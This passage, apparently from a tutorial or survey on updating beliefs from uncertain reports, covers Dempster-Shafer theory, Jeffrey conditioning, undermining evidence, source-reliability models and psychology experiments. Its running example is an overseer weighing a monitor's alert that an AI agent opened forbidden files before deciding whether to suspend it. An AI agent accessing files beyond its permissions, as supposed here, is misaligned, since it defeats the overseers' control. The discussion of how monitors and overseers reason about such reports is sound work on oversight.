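| 0.9 on E, 0.1 on not-E | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0.8 on E, 0.2 on "don't know" | 0.357 | Belief 0.8, plausibility 1 | 0.82 |

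When the input puts 0.2 on "don't know", Dubois and Prade's formula gives a probability of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.82 that the agent opened the files, because the agent opened them if the source is sound and the prior of 0.1 still applies if it isn't. Credence in H becomes 0.68, enough to suspend the agent at a threshold of 0.5. This credence is too high in the running example, because 0.8 was the overseer's trust in the source before it reported something improbable, and such a report should lower that trust. The formula suits an overseer who has already reconsidered that trust after seeing the report.

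Dubois and Prade object to Dempster's rule because it treats old beliefs and new evidence the same way, although updating is supposed to change old beliefs in response to new evidence. Suppose an overseer is certain that no breach happened, then receives a report that puts 0.99 on E (a breach happened) and 0.01 on "don't know". Dempster's rule leaves the overseer certain that there was no breach. Dubois and Prade's rule gives no answer, which at least alerts the overseer to a problem.

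### Pearl's objections and the replies

Pearl argues that belief functions can't represent much of what people actually know, especially conditional probabilities. The overseer's own figures illustrate this. Suppose they know that a badly behaved model opens forbidden files with probability 0.4 and a well-behaved one with probability 0.025, but they have no prior for H. Whatever that prior might be, they can be sure of these minimum probabilities:

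- no breach: 0.6
- a breach: 0.025
- H and E both true, or both false: 0.4
- exactly one of H and E true: 0.025

Each single combination of H and E could have a probability of 0, so none can have any mass. The four minimums would then have to be the masses on the four pairs of combinations, but they add up to 1.05, and masses must add up to 1. So no belief function can express what this overseer knows, even though the theory is meant to handle a missing prior.

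People who build systems with belief functions often get around this by translating "if A then B" into "either A is false or B is true" and giving that claim a mass. Pearl shows how this translation can fail. Suppose A supports B to degree 0.9 and not-A supports B to degree 0.7. Someone who doesn't know whether A is true should still give B support of at least 0.7, but the translation gives 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63.

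His objection to updating uses the Three Prisoners puzzle, which is close to Monty Hall. In an overseer's version, exactly one of three agents opened the files, and each agent's guilt has a mass of 1/3. An engineer who knows which one did it agrees to name an innocent agent other than the first. The overseer doesn't know how the engineer would choose if the first agent were guilty. When the engineer names the second agent, Dempster's rule raises both the belief and the plausibility that the first agent is guilty to 1/2. Naming the third agent would do the same. If the threshold for suspension is a belief of 0.4, the overseer would suspend the first agent after either answer but not before asking, so they might as well suspend it without asking.

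This violates what Pearl calls the sandwich principle: if a claim deserves one degree of belief when B is true and another when B is false, it deserves something in between when you don't know whether B is true. He traces the failure to the nature of belief itself, and illustrates it with an example that involves no rescaling. Mary has made either a ham or a turkey sandwich, Peter will toss a coin to guess which, and Paul wins $1,000 if Peter is right. Paul's belief that he will win is 0, because neither result of the toss guarantees it. Learning that the sandwich is ham would raise his belief to 1/2, and so would learning that it is turkey.

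Fagin and Halpern proposed an alternative rule that updates the whole set of probabilities behind a belief function. In the example of the three agents, it gives the first agent an interval from 0 to 1/2, which correctly reflects the overseer's ignorance of the engineer's habits. Pearl objects that the rule can't process evidence one item at a time. Dubois and Prade object that it often leaves people knowing less than before, and compare the process to "oblivion rather than learning".

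Defenders of the theory reject an assumption behind these criticisms. Smets says that Bayesians assume a probability for every question, including how an unsound source would behave, and calls this a dogma. Without that assumption, Dempster's rule can't be faulted for failing to give 0.5, because 0.5 is no longer the correct credence. Dubois and Prade add that belief measures certainty on a scale where 0 means a lack of support, and need not be a lower limit on some hidden probability. On this view, a belief of 0.8 with a plausibility of 1 accurately states what one report establishes, and a single credence would hide how little the overseer knows.

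This is a reasonable defence of belief functions as a way to record evidence, but it is less convincing once the overseer has to act. Smets proposes keeping belief functions for evidence and converting them to probabilities only for decisions, usually by dividing the belief assigned to "don't know" equally among the possibilities. *A Discussion of Dempster-Shafer Theory and its Application to Identification Fusion* describes this method and three others. The four methods give very different answers for the single report.

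| How to convert the masses into probabilities | Probability of E |
|---|---|
| Give "don't know" to the less supported possibility until the two are even | 0.8 |
| Rescale the plausibilities to add up to 1 | 0.833 |
| Share "don't know" equally | 0.9 |
| Share "don't know" in proportion to existing support | Almost 1 |

All four would put H at 0.667 or higher and lead the overseer to suspend the agent, because none uses the low base rate of breaches. Equal sharing gives 0.9, the same figure that comes from confusing a source's accuracy with the probability of the event. Equal sharing does fix the sandwich example, where Paul's chance of winning becomes 1/2 throughout, but not the three-agent example, where the first agent's probability still rises from 1/3 to 1/2 after either answer.

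Pearl accepts that belief is sometimes the right quantity. For example, years after a project ends, someone might ask for the probability that the manager was forced to make a certain decision. An auditor's question about whether the records prove a breach is similar, and the answer is 0.8. An overseer deciding whether to suspend an agent, however, needs to know how likely it is that the breach happened.

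Pearl also suggests that people often speak in terms of support. Someone who says "I think it's true, but I'm only 20 percent sure" usually expects the listener to become more confident. Support of 0.2 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 1/(1 − 0.2), or 1.25 to 1, which raises credence slightly. The message "unauthorised file access, 0.9" therefore has a third possible meaning, that the evidence supports a breach to degree 0.9. On that reading, the ratio is 10 to 1, and an overseer with a prior of 0.1 should move to 0.526.

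## When the source itself may be unreliable

Before the report arrived, the overseer had a credence of 0.8 in S, the claim that the source is sound. But a report is evidence about its source as well as the event it describes. If a colleague claims to have seen a leopard in the car park, you may start to doubt the colleague's reliability. An overseer should likewise revise their trust in the source when they revise their credence in the breach.

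### Updating on the event and the source together

E and S start out independent, so multiplying their probabilities gives the credence in each of the four combinations. The overseer then multiplies each credence by the probability of a report in that case and divides each product by their sum, 0.18.

| Combination | Before | Probability of a report | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound source, files opened | 0.08 | 1 | 0.444 |
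| Unsound source, files opened | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.056 |
| Sound source, files not opened | 0.72 | 0 | 0 |
| Unsound source, files not opened | 0.18 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Credence in E is 0.5, as in earlier sections. Credence in S has fallen from 0.8 to 0.444, even though the overseer's only evidence about the source's performance is this report. Breaches happen on 10 percent of occasions, so a sound source reports one 10 percent of the time, while an unsound source reports one 50 percent of the time. The report therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.2 for soundness, which lowers the odds from 4:1 to 0.8:1.

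The more surprising the report, the further trust in the source falls. With a prior of 0.01 for the breach, trust would have dropped to 0.074. With a prior of 0.5, it would have stayed at 0.8. Under the original prior, if the source reports that nothing happened, as the overseer expected, trust rises to 0.878. The source reports a breach 18 percent of the time and denies one 82 percent of the time, so the average trust after a message is still 0.8.

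The overseer should apply the lower trust figure to the source's report about the next occasion, not use it to reweigh this one. Reweighing would count the improbability of the breach twice. With trust at 0.444, a report would have a likelihood ratio of only 2.6 to 1 for E, and starting again from 0.1 would give 0.224.

### Exposing the source

Suppose an engineer discovers that the monitor had lost its connection to the agent's computer and was filing alerts at random. Only the two "unsound" rows of the table remain. Their credences, 0.056 and 0.5, are in a ratio of 1 to 9, so credence in E returns to 0.1 and credence in H to 0.2. If the engineer instead finds that the monitor is sound, only the first row remains, so E becomes certain and credence in H rises to 0.8.

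The first discovery is an example of undermining, which removes a report's support for a claim without being evidence against the claim itself. Pryor's *Problems for Credulism* (2013) gives a case in which Ursula says that Ernie has no idea what species Precious is and is just guessing. Her remark takes away Ernie's support for his claim, though she may have no opinion about the species herself. In the same way, the engineer's discovery puts E back at 0.1 and no lower, because a disconnected monitor is not evidence that the agent behaved well.

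The rules in this table all start from the same report, but only the first handles the discovery correctly.

| How the overseer took in the report | E after the report | E if the source proves unsound | E if the source proves sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning on R, with S in the model | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Hard conditioning on E | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Jeffrey's rule on E and not-E | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
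| Virtual evidence of 9 to 1 for E alone | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

As expected, an overseer who became certain of the breach stays certain. The result for Jeffrey's rule is more surprising, because the overseer correctly set a modest credence of 0.5. Their credence in a breach stays at 0.5 whether they learn that the report was worthless or that the source is always right.

Virtual evidence fails in the same way if the overseer attaches the ratio to E alone. It works if they enter a likelihood for each of the four combinations, using the column of report probabilities in the first table. Similarly, in Dempster-Shafer theory, an overseer who stores only "0.8 on E, 0.2 on don't know" will still have a belief of 0.8 in E after the discovery. An overseer who instead assigns 0.8 to "sound source and files opened" and 0.2 to "unsound source" will return to a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1, the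 state of ignorance they started in.

### Weisberg's jellybean

*Commutativity or Holism?* (Weisberg, 2009) began a long debate about the failure of Jeffrey's rule in that table. In the paper's main example, you see what looks like a red jellybean, and your credence that it is red rises from 0.1 to 0.9. You then notice that the lights have a red tint. Your credence should go back to 0.1, since a jellybean of any colour might look red in that light. But learning about the tint before you looked would not have changed your credence, because the tint alone is no evidence about the jellybean's colour.

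Weisberg proves that Jeffrey's rule can't produce this retreat if you apply it to "red" and "not red". His proof carries over to the overseer in three steps:

1. Before the report, P(S given E) and P(S given not-E) are both 0.8, because the source's soundness has nothing to do with what the agent does.
2. Jeffrey's rule on E and not-E is rigid, so it leaves both of these at 0.8. S therefore has the same probability whether or not E is true, which means that E and S are still independent.
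3. Independence works in both directions, so P(E given not-S) equals P(E), which is now 0.5.

News that undermines a source has to be irrelevant to the claim E at first and become relevant once the evidence has arrived. Rigidity rules out that change, so under Jeffrey conditioning such news can lower the overseer's credence in E only if it was evidence against E from the start.

### Order and background belief

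Weisberg presents this as part of his dilemma between commutativity and holism. Commutativity is the requirement that the order in which the same information arrives shouldn't matter. Holism is the view that the effect of any experience on any belief depends on background beliefs.

He asks for very little commutativity. Order matters when a traffic light looks red and then green, but someone who both sees and hears the rain should reach the same view of the weather whichever came first. Similarly, whether you notice the jellybean or the lights first, you should end up no more confident that the jellybean is red than you were at the start.

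Weisberg needs a much stronger form of holism. Suppose you retreat from "the jellybean is red" to "the jellybean looks red to me". Weisberg imagines a phone call from a neurology laboratory telling you that you are a poor judge of your own colour experiences. A holist thinks that this should shake even the more cautious belief, and that any belief drawn from experience could be shaken by some possible discovery.

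Under hard conditioning, if a red look always makes you certain that the jellybean is red, it does so even when you already know about the lights, which violates holism. You could instead condition on something weaker whenever you know about the lights. But then order matters, because someone who saw the jellybean first ends up certain that it is red, and someone who saw the lights first doesn't.

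For Jeffrey's rule, Weisberg relies on Carl Wagner's 2002 theorem. Under mild conditions, if two Jeffrey updates lead to the same credences in either order, each must have the same Bayes factor whether it comes first or second. The first look at the jellybean moved the odds that it was red from 1:9 to 9:1, a factor of 81. So the look must also have a factor of 81 for someone who already knows that the lights are red, raising that person's credence that the jellybean is red from 0.1 to 0.9.

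The overseer's calculation seems to avoid the dilemma. If the report arrives first, credence in E rises to 0.5, then returns to 0.1 when the engineer exposes the source. If the engineer's discovery comes first, the report has no effect and credence stays at 0.1. The final credence is the same in either order, but the report has a factor of 9 in the first case and 1 in the second. This is consistent with Wagner's theorem, because the overseer conditioned on R in a model that contains S and never applied Jeffrey's rule to E and not-E.

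Weisberg would answer that the overseer has only moved the problem to R, since they might have misread the screen or opened a message sent to test the alert system. But they can reread the message and ask who sent it, and the remaining doubt will change few decisions. The dilemma is harder to avoid for an overseer who has only an impression from a messy log.

### The finer partition

Wagner (2011), in *Is conditioning really incompatible with holism?*, replies that Weisberg applied Jeffrey's rule to a partition for which rigidity fails. Rigidity also fails in the overseer's case. After the report, P(S given E) should rise from 0.8 to 0.889, because a sound source was more likely than an unsound one to report a real breach. P(S given not-E) should fall from 0.8 to 0, because a sound source never reports a breach that didn't happen.

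Wagner's remedy is to use a suitable partition. Here the four combinations of E and S will do.

| Combination | Before | Jeffrey's rule on E and not-E | Jeffrey's rule on all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound source, files opened | 0.08 | 0.4 | 0.444 |
| Unsound source, files opened | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.056 |
| Sound source, files not opened | 0.72 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Unsound source, files not opened | 0.18 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
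| E if the source proves unsound | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Both versions give E a probability of 0.5 and H a probability of 0.467. They differ only in how they divide credence between sound and unsound sources. This difference has no effect until someone learns more about the source, so an overseer could use the coarse version for months without noticing a problem.

The fine version gets the right answer because the overseer entered the right four numbers, which Jeffrey's rule did not supply. Weisberg anticipated the move to a finer partition and objects that a fine enough partition makes the rule empty. He thinks the only interesting question left is which partition and numbers should be used for a given experience, which he calls the inputs problem. Jeffrey thought that no standard of rationality applies to these inputs. Weisberg disagrees, pointing out that someone who smells strawberries and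 becomes more confident in Marxism is surely making a mistake.

Miller (2016), in *Updating, undermining, and perceptual learning*, accepts that the result of an update depends largely on its inputs. He argues that Bayesians should have expected this, because conditioning never covered the initial changes in credence that come from experience. Rigidity protects the independence only of the members of the partition, so if those members are conjunctions such as "sound source and files opened", the parts of each conjunction can become dependent on each other.

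Miller also shows why separate judgements about the parts aren't enough. Someone who is 0.7 confident that a ball is red and 0.9 confident that it is spherical may have any credence from 0.6 to 0.7 that it is both. The range is much wider for the overseer. Suppose that after the report they record only their credences in E and S, correctly, as 0.5 and 0.444. Their credence that both are true could be anything from 0 to 0.444. If the source is then exposed as unreliable, their credence in E falls to 0.1 at the upper end of that range and rises to 0.9 at the lower end. If they assume E and S are independent, it stays at 0.5.

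Miller's *Holistic Conditionalization and Underminable Perceptual Learning* (2019) acknowledges that its rule leaves most of what is interesting about undermining to the choice of inputs, which a person makes before applying the rule. This drawback is minor for an overseer with a written report, because the error rates of sound and unsound sources determine all four input numbers.

Lange (2024), in *Jeffrey Conditionalization Permits Undermining*, also argues that the proper partition solves the problem. *Jeffrey conditioning, rigidity, and the defeasible red jelly bean* (2014) more modestly recommends using the rule for particular propositions, not for everything a person believes. The overseer's figures support this. Jeffrey's rule on E and not-E gives the right credence in H, because the report does not change P(H given E) or P(H given not-E), but it gives the wrong credence in S. An overseer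 who uses the coarse partition to judge the model, and judges the source separately, makes no mistake until one question bears on the other. The 2014 paper concedes that Weisberg's problems about order and inputs remain, and argues that they become more pressing once we recognise how much depends on background information.

### Forgetting where a belief came from

Huber (2014), in *For True Conditionalizers Weisberg’s Paradox is a False Alarm*, defends the coarse partition itself. In his version, Sophia looks at a sock and later learns that the lighting makes all socks look red. He lists the claims that Weisberg finds plausible and that can't all be true:

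1. Her credence that the sock is red starts at 0.1.
2. Looking at it raises her credence to 0.9, by Jeffrey's rule on "red" and "not red".
3. Learning about the lighting returns it to 0.1.
4. At the start, she regards the lighting and the sock's colour as independent.

Most people would give up the second claim, but Huber gives up the third. If Jeffrey's rule on "red" and "not red" fully describes what happened to Sophia, then her credence about the colour changed without her forming any opinion about why. For all she believes, the cause was something she saw or heard, clairvoyance or a lapse of rationality, so news about the lighting gives her no reason to change her mind. Readers think it should matter to her because they know that she was looking at the sock. If Sophia had even a hunch that she was, the partition would have to include other propositions and the paradox would not arise.

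Sophia's position is odd for someone looking at a sock, but many files put an overseer in it. An overseer might find "breach, credence 0.5" in last month's notes, with no mention of where the figure came from. When the engineer reveals that the monitor is unreliable, this overseer has no reason to connect the two, so the 0.5 stays in the file. Huber concludes that undermining may limit where people can apply Jeffrey's rule but doesn't make the rule invalid. Weisberg later extended his criticism to Dempster-Shafer theory and to ranking theory, which grades beliefs by how firmly a person holds them. Huber argues that parallel considerations also answer this extended criticism.

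Huber also notes that if Sophia conditioned on "the sock appears red", her credence that the lighting makes all socks look red would presumably rise, since such lighting would explain the appearance. The overseer loses trust after R in the same way.

### Gallow's rule

In *How to Learn from Theory-Dependent Evidence; or Commutativity and Holism* (2014), Gallow agrees with Weisberg that the existing rules can't handle undermining, and proposes a new one. He thinks the evidence an experience provides can depend on which background theory is true. For example, Sabeen sees what looks like a red cube. If the lighting is normal, her evidence is that the cube is red. If it is trick lighting, which can make a cube look any colour, she has no evidence about the cube's colour.

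Gallow argues against conditioning on "if the lighting is normal, the cube is red". Sabeen starts with a credence of 0.9 in normal lighting and thinks the cube equally likely to be red or green. Conditioning on the "if" sentence rules out normal lighting with a green cube, which had a credence of 0.45, and so raises her credence in trick lighting from 0.1 to 0.182. But the cube was no more likely to look red under trick lighting than under normal lighting, so her credence in trick lighting shouldn't change. The overseer's equivalent is to condition on "if the source is sound, the agent opened the files", which gives E a credence of 0.357, the same figure that Dempster's rule produced from the same prior.

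Gallow's first rule updates separately under each theory and then averages:

new P(H) = sum of old P(H given T and the evidence that T implies) × old P(T), over every background theory T

This gives Sabeen a probability of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95 that the cube is red. If she then learns that the lighting is a trick, her credence correctly drops back to 0.5.

For the overseer, the rule gives E a credence of 0.82, as Dubois and Prade's formula did. If the source proves unsound, E returns to 0.1, so the rule passes the test that Jeffrey's rule on E and not-E failed. But 0.82 is again too high, because the rule leaves trust in the source at 0.8 however improbable the report is. Miller finds it implausible for perception too that confidence in background theories never changes, because if the lighting is either normal or red, seeing a red hat should make red lighting more likely.

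Gallow's second rule multiplies each theory's old probability by a factor that measures how well the theory predicted the evidence. A sound source files a report with probability 0.1 and an unsound one with probability 0.5, and the overall probability of a report is 0.18. The factors are therefore 0.1 / 0.18 for S, the theory that the source is sound, and 0.5 / 0.18 for not-S. The probability of S falls from 0.8 to 0.444, and that of not-S rises from 0.2 to 0.556. After the report, E has probability 1 given S and 0.1 given not-S, so credence in E becomes 0.444 × 1 + 0.556 × 0.1 = 0.5.

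Huber and Miller both point out that Gallow's rules are special cases of Jeffrey's rule on a finer partition. In *The Art of Learning*, however, Konek agrees with Weisberg that Jeffrey's rule conflicts with holism, and proposes another policy, which he defends on grounds of accuracy.

For someone who reviews reports, the two sides differ less than they appear to. Wagner's partition, Gallow's second rule and conditioning on R all give 0.5, and return to 0.1 when the source fails. All three require the probability that a sound source would make the report and the probability that an unsound source would. In the failed cases, the overseer mistakenly recorded only how the report changed the probability of E and left out S.

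### A second report

A second report may come from a different source, from the same source, or from someone who forwarded the first report. The overseer's credences should differ in each case, even if the wording is identical.

| Second message | Credence in E | First source is sound | Credence in H | E if the first source proves unsound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.444 | 0.467 | 0.1 |
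| A copy of the first report | 0.5 | 0.444 | 0.467 | 0.1 |
| A new report from the same source | 0.654 | 0.615 | 0.569 | 0.1 |
| A report from an equally good, independent source | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.733 | 0.5 |

Two independent sources that both report E each contribute a likelihood ratio of 9 to 1. Their agreement also restores the trust in the first source that its report had lowered. A single source reporting a rare event is probably wrong, or right only by luck, but two unsound sources seldom make the same false report by chance, so credence that each source is sound returns to exactly 0.8. If one later proves unsound, the other's report still counts, and the probability of E falls to 0.5.

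When one source reports twice, its soundness affects both reports. A sound source that reported once would certainly report again. In the running example, an unsound source decides whether to report by tossing a coin each time, so it files two reports with probability 0.25. The joint probability of a breach and two reports is 0.1 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.25) = 0.085, and that of no breach and two reports is 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.045. The probability of a breach given two reports is therefore 0.085 / (0.085 + 0.045) = 0.654. Treating the reports as independent would give 0.9 and wrongly imply that exposing the source as unsound removes only half of the evidence, when it removes all of it.

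The 0.654 holds only if an unsound source tosses its coin again for each report, but broken equipment more often repeats its error. If an unsound monitor repeats its first answer 90 percent of the time, the second report raises the probability of E only from 0.5 to 0.524. If it always repeats its answer, the probability stays at 0.5. Two monitors that read the same log have a similar problem, because a corrupted log will mislead both, however well each of them works.

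Overseers may not know whether a second report comes from an independent source or is a copy of the first. Suppose they think each equally likely, and that a copier always forwards the first report. Agreement between the reports is certain if the second is a copy and only 50 percent likely if it is independent, so seeing them agree raises the probability of a copy from 0.5 to 0.667. Credence in E should therefore be 0.633 rather than 0.7, the midpoint between 0.5 (for a copy) and 0.9 (for an independent source).

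If the source that reported a breach later reports that there was none, it can't be sound, and credence in E returns to 0.1. If a second, independent source denies the breach instead, credence in E also returns to 0.1, but credence that the first source is sound falls to 0.089, while credence that the second is sound stays at 0.8. The two sources started with the same record, and they are treated differently only because the second reported what the overseer already expected.

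### Models of source reliability

Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann developed the best-known model of this kind in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003). In their model, an unreliable source gives a positive report with a fixed probability, which the running example sets at 0.5. A positive report raises trust in the source if the event's prior probability was above this fixed probability and lowers trust if it was below. If unsound monitors raised alarms only 10 percent of the time, the report would leave trust at 0.8, and the probability of E would rise to 0.82.

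Erik Olsson's model instead gives each source a probability of being right, and lets the listener spread their credence over every possible value. Some of those values are below one half, so a source may be systematically wrong. This matters even for a simple monitor. Suppose the overseer keeps a credence of 0.8 in a sound source but divides the rest equally between a monitor that reports at random and one whose labels for "opened" and "did not open" somebody has swapped. After a report of a breach, the credences are:

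- 0.364 that the monitor is sound
- 0.227 that it reports at random
- 0.409 that it has swapped labels

Swapped labels started with a probability of 0.1 and are now the most likely explanation. Credence in E is 0.386 instead of 0.5. If an engineer confirms that the labels are swapped, credence in E falls to 0. This is no longer undermining, because the report has become good evidence that there was no breach.

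Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, in *Formal Models of Source Reliability* (2021), compare the two approaches conceptually and in simulations. They find surprising similarities and relevant differences, and conclude that important questions about how people ought to judge sources remain unresolved, including whether people should judge a source by how well its reports fit what they already believe.

### How distrust can protect a mistaken prior

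On a single occasion, the loss of trust is correct if the prior is correct. Of the 180 reports expected on 1,000 such occasions, only 80 come from a sound source. But someone whose prior is badly wrong will lose trust in the sources that could have corrected it. If two overseers start with credences of 0.1 and 0.9 in a breach, the same report makes both more confident of the breach, but the first lowers their trust in the source to 0.444 while the second raises it to 0.878. They will therefore give its next report different weight.

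Suppose that in the running example the agent opens forbidden files on every occasion, and a perfectly sound source reports it every time. The overseer conditions correctly on each report, using the original figures and treating the occasions as independent given the model's character and the source's soundness.

| Reports in a row | Source is sound | Latest breach happened | Credence in H |
|---|---|---|---|
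| 1 | 0.444 | 0.5 | 0.467 |
| 2 | 0.342 | 0.408 | 0.468 |
| 5 | 0.208 | 0.287 | 0.366 |
| 10 | 0.079 | 0.171 | 0.263 |

Although every report is true, the overseer trusts the reports less and less. As the breaches continue, its credence in H never reaches the suspension threshold of 0.5 and eventually falls back to 0.2. This happens because the overseer assumed that even a badly behaved model breaches its permissions on only 40 percent of occasions. Ten breaches in a row would then be very unlikely, and ten alarms are more probable if the monitor raises them at random, with a 50 percent chance each time.

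The arithmetic is correct, so the error is in the assumptions. The overseer assigned zero probability to an agent that breaches every time. If they had assigned it even 1 percent, ten reports would have raised that to about 97 percent. This answers part of the objection, because an overseer who gives the truth some prior probability can correct the error. It helps less in practice, since people rarely know which possibility they have left out.

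A more dependable remedy is to judge the source by something other than the prior. An unconfirmed report of a breach lowers trust in the source from 0.8 to 0.444. If the overseer then checks directly and finds that the breach happened, trust rises to 0.889, because a sound source was twice as likely as an unsound one to report it. Suppose the overseer in the table, having nearly dismissed the source after five reports, inspects the files for one of them and confirms the breach. Credence that the source is sound rises from 0.208 to 0.724, and credence in H from 0.366 to 0.945.

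## How people update on uncertain reports

Few people who read an incident report will do the calculations in the earlier sections. They will judge intuitively how likely the event is and what it would mean. Psychologists have compared such judgements with the rules since the early 1970s. Schum (1973), introducing a journal issue on the subject, noted that researchers increasingly recognised that many inferences pass through a chain of uncertain events.

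### Reports from an unreliable source

One early question was whether people treat a probable event as certain. Johnson's *The Effect of Data Source Reliability on Intuitive Inference* (1974) describes two shortcuts that would have roughly this effect. In the "as if" strategy, a person ignores the source's unreliability and gives the report as much weight as the event itself. An overseer who did this would use a likelihood ratio of 16 for H instead of 3.5 and give H a probability of 0.8, as in hard conditioning on E.

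Gettys, Kelly and Peterson (1973) examined a "best guess" strategy, in which a person reasons as if the most likely event were certain and may then adjust the answer slightly to allow for doubt. An overseer who correctly gave E a probability of 0.5 would have no best guess, because neither possibility is more likely. But an overseer who mistook the source's 90 percent accuracy for the probability of a breach would take a breach as the best guess.

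Johnson tested 22 enlisted men who had recently finished training as image interpreters for the US Army. Each problem gave them reports from a source of known reliability, and they had to say which of two hypotheses was more likely and at what odds. Their odds varied with the reliability of the source, so they were not simply assuming that the reported events had happened. Overall, their odds were less extreme than Bayes' theorem required. Psychologists call this tendency conservatism and had already found it with reliable data. But as reliability fell, the men's odds rose relative to the correct ones, and with the least reliable sources they were generally too extreme.

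Johnson concluded from the men's comments and answers that they judged how strong the evidence would be if it were true, then multiplied that strength by the source's reliability. The table shows how a simple version of this method goes wrong. Its figures are invented and describe a symmetrical problem with two possible events, where each hypothesis favours a different event and does so equally strongly.

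| Likelihood ratio of the event | Accuracy of the source | Correct ratio for the report | Event's ratio × accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.9 | 4.6 | 8.1 |
| 9 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 5.4 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.2 |

Multiplying works acceptably for weak evidence but badly overstates strong evidence from a poor source. A source with an accuracy of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, so its reports should have a ratio of 1, but multiplying gives the stronger event a ratio of 4.5.

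Johnson summarises earlier experiments that found the same pattern. David Schum and two colleagues flashed data on a screen so briefly that participants couldn't be sure what they had seen. Participants overestimated how much the data showed, and the error was larger for stronger data. They apparently didn't realise that a given loss of reliability should weaken strong evidence more than weak evidence. In the table, lowering the accuracy from 0.9 to 0.6 reduces the stronger report from 4.6 to 1.4 but the weaker one only from 1.7 to 1.1. Kurt Snapper and Dennis Fryback, who suggested that people multiply, got similar results with a source of known reliability.

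An overseer who multiplied 16 by 0.9 would get a likelihood ratio of 14.4 and put the probability of H at 0.783. That is almost the same result as hard conditioning gives, though the overseer would believe they had allowed for the source's errors. Conservatism would lower the figure, but we can't predict from these experiments by how much on a different task.

### Evidence that is only probable

Other experiments gave people a new probability for an event instead of the reliability of a source. Jeffrey's rule needs this probability as its input. Mastropasqua, Crupi and Tentori studied judgements based on such probabilities in *Broadening the study of inductive reasoning* (2010), and Mastropasqua's thesis, *Bayesian confirmation by uncertain evidence* (2009), describes two experiments in detail.

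In the first, 33 students at the University of Trento considered 1,000 fellow students, half of them men, divided into groups of ten. A computer chose a group at random and then a student from it. If the group had eight men and two women, the student was male with probability 0.8. Participants then judged how strongly this information supported or counted against four claims, such as that the student owned a €10,000 motorbike or usually wore eye make-up. They did this for seven probabilities from 0 to 1, then estimated how many of the men and how many of the women each claim was true of.

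From each participant's estimates, Mastropasqua used Jeffrey's rule to calculate how much the information should have changed the odds on each claim. One of the two measures of impact was:

impact = (new odds − old odds) / (new odds + old odds)

In the overseer's case, the report raises the odds on H from 0.25 to 0.875, an impact of 0.56. Confirming the breach would raise them to 4, an impact of 0.88. The students did well by this measure. Only 17 of their 924 judgements broke the basic requirement that impact be positive when the claim's probability rises, zero when it stays the same and negative when it falls. Judged impact had an average correlation of 0.91 with calculated impact, compared with 0.66 with the claim's final probability.

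In the second experiment, 34 other students saw a photograph of the chosen student's hand and judged for themselves how likely it was to be a man's. More of their judgements broke the requirement, 63 of 952, but the average correlation was still 0.90.

These results show that people can take uncertainty about an event into account when they judge a further claim. They don't show that people get the size of the change right, because someone who overstated every impact by half would have the same correlation. The experiments also couldn't show whether people confuse likelihoods with new credences, because half the students were men, so 0.8 gives the same answer whether it is read as a likelihood or as a new credence.

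*Updating beliefs in light of uncertain evidence* (Zhao and Osherson, 2010) tested rigidity, the assumption behind Jeffrey's rule. The first experiment used Jeffrey's example of someone who looks at a piece of cloth by candlelight and becomes more confident, but not certain, of its colour. The second used one scenario where rigidity seemed justified and another where it didn't. People's judgements roughly followed Jeffrey's principle, and a repeat of the second experiment with 330 people recruited online gave similar results.

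Average judgements can hide how people reach them, though. In experiments on premises such as "there is an 80 percent chance that falcons have an ulnar artery", Jeffrey's rule sometimes predicted the average answer well, but a closer analysis suggested that participants attended mainly to the more probable parts of the calculation, which is close to the "best guess" strategy. An overseer who reasoned this way after a colleague's considered judgement of 0.9 would give little weight to the remaining 0.1 and make only a modest error, putting H at about 0.8 instead of 0.733. If the colleague's judgement were 0.6, the error would be much larger, because the correct figure for H is 0.533.

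Tentori, Chater and Crupi (2016) asked people to judge both the impact of evidence and the final probability of a hypothesis, using the same material. People judged impact more accurately and more consistently over time. That is some reason to ask a witness how strongly the evidence points to a breach before asking how likely the breach is. But impact judgements have faults too. In *Second-order probability affects hypothesis confirmation*, by Tentori, Crupi and Osherson, people judged evidence to be weaker when the probabilities behind it were themselves uncertain. For a single report, that uncertainty need not matter. If an overseer thinks the false alarm rate is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.15, the average is still 0.1, and the report still has a ratio of 9 to 1.

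### Two positive tests out of three

Specialists also disagree about how to combine several uncertain results. For *Getting Wiser from Multiple Data*, Jacobs (2024) sent a problem to about a hundred academic colleagues in AI and medical statistics, and 17 replied. In the problem, a disease affects 5 percent of people, and a test is positive for 90 percent of those who have it and negative for 60 percent of those who don't. Jacobs asked for the probability that someone with two positive results and one negative has the disease.

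One positive result raises the probability from 5 to 10.6 percent, and one negative result lowers it to 0.9 percent. The method that Jacobs associates with Jeffrey averages these, with a weight of two-thirds for the positive results and one-third for the negative:

2/3 × 10.6% + 1/3 × 0.9% = 7.3%

The method he associates with Pearl multiplies the likelihood ratios of the three results. Each of the two positives has a ratio of 0.9 / 0.4 = 2.25, and the negative has a ratio of 0.1 / 0.6, or 1/6. The product is 2.25 × 2.25 / 6 = 0.84, which lowers the probability of disease to 4.3 percent, whereas the other method raises it.

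The answer of 7.3 percent is right if the tests came from three different people. The two who tested positive each have a 10.6 percent chance of being ill and the one who tested negative has a 0.9 percent chance, so 7.3 percent is their average. If one person took the test three times, and its errors are independent, the answer is 4.3 percent. Jacobs suggests informally that the probability should rise, because two positives out of three is more than the expected 42.5 percent. That argument fails for a single patient, because this test misses few ill people, and its one negative result outweighs the two positives.

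Jacobs deliberately did not say whether the tests were on one person, and asked colleagues to state their interpretation rather than ask for clarification, so some of the disagreement comes from different readings of the question. Respondents in AI mostly used Pearl's method throughout. Most in medical statistics calculated the probability of the three results as if the tests were independent, as one would for three people, but nobody used the matching Jeffrey update. Three of them switched to Pearl's method for the update.

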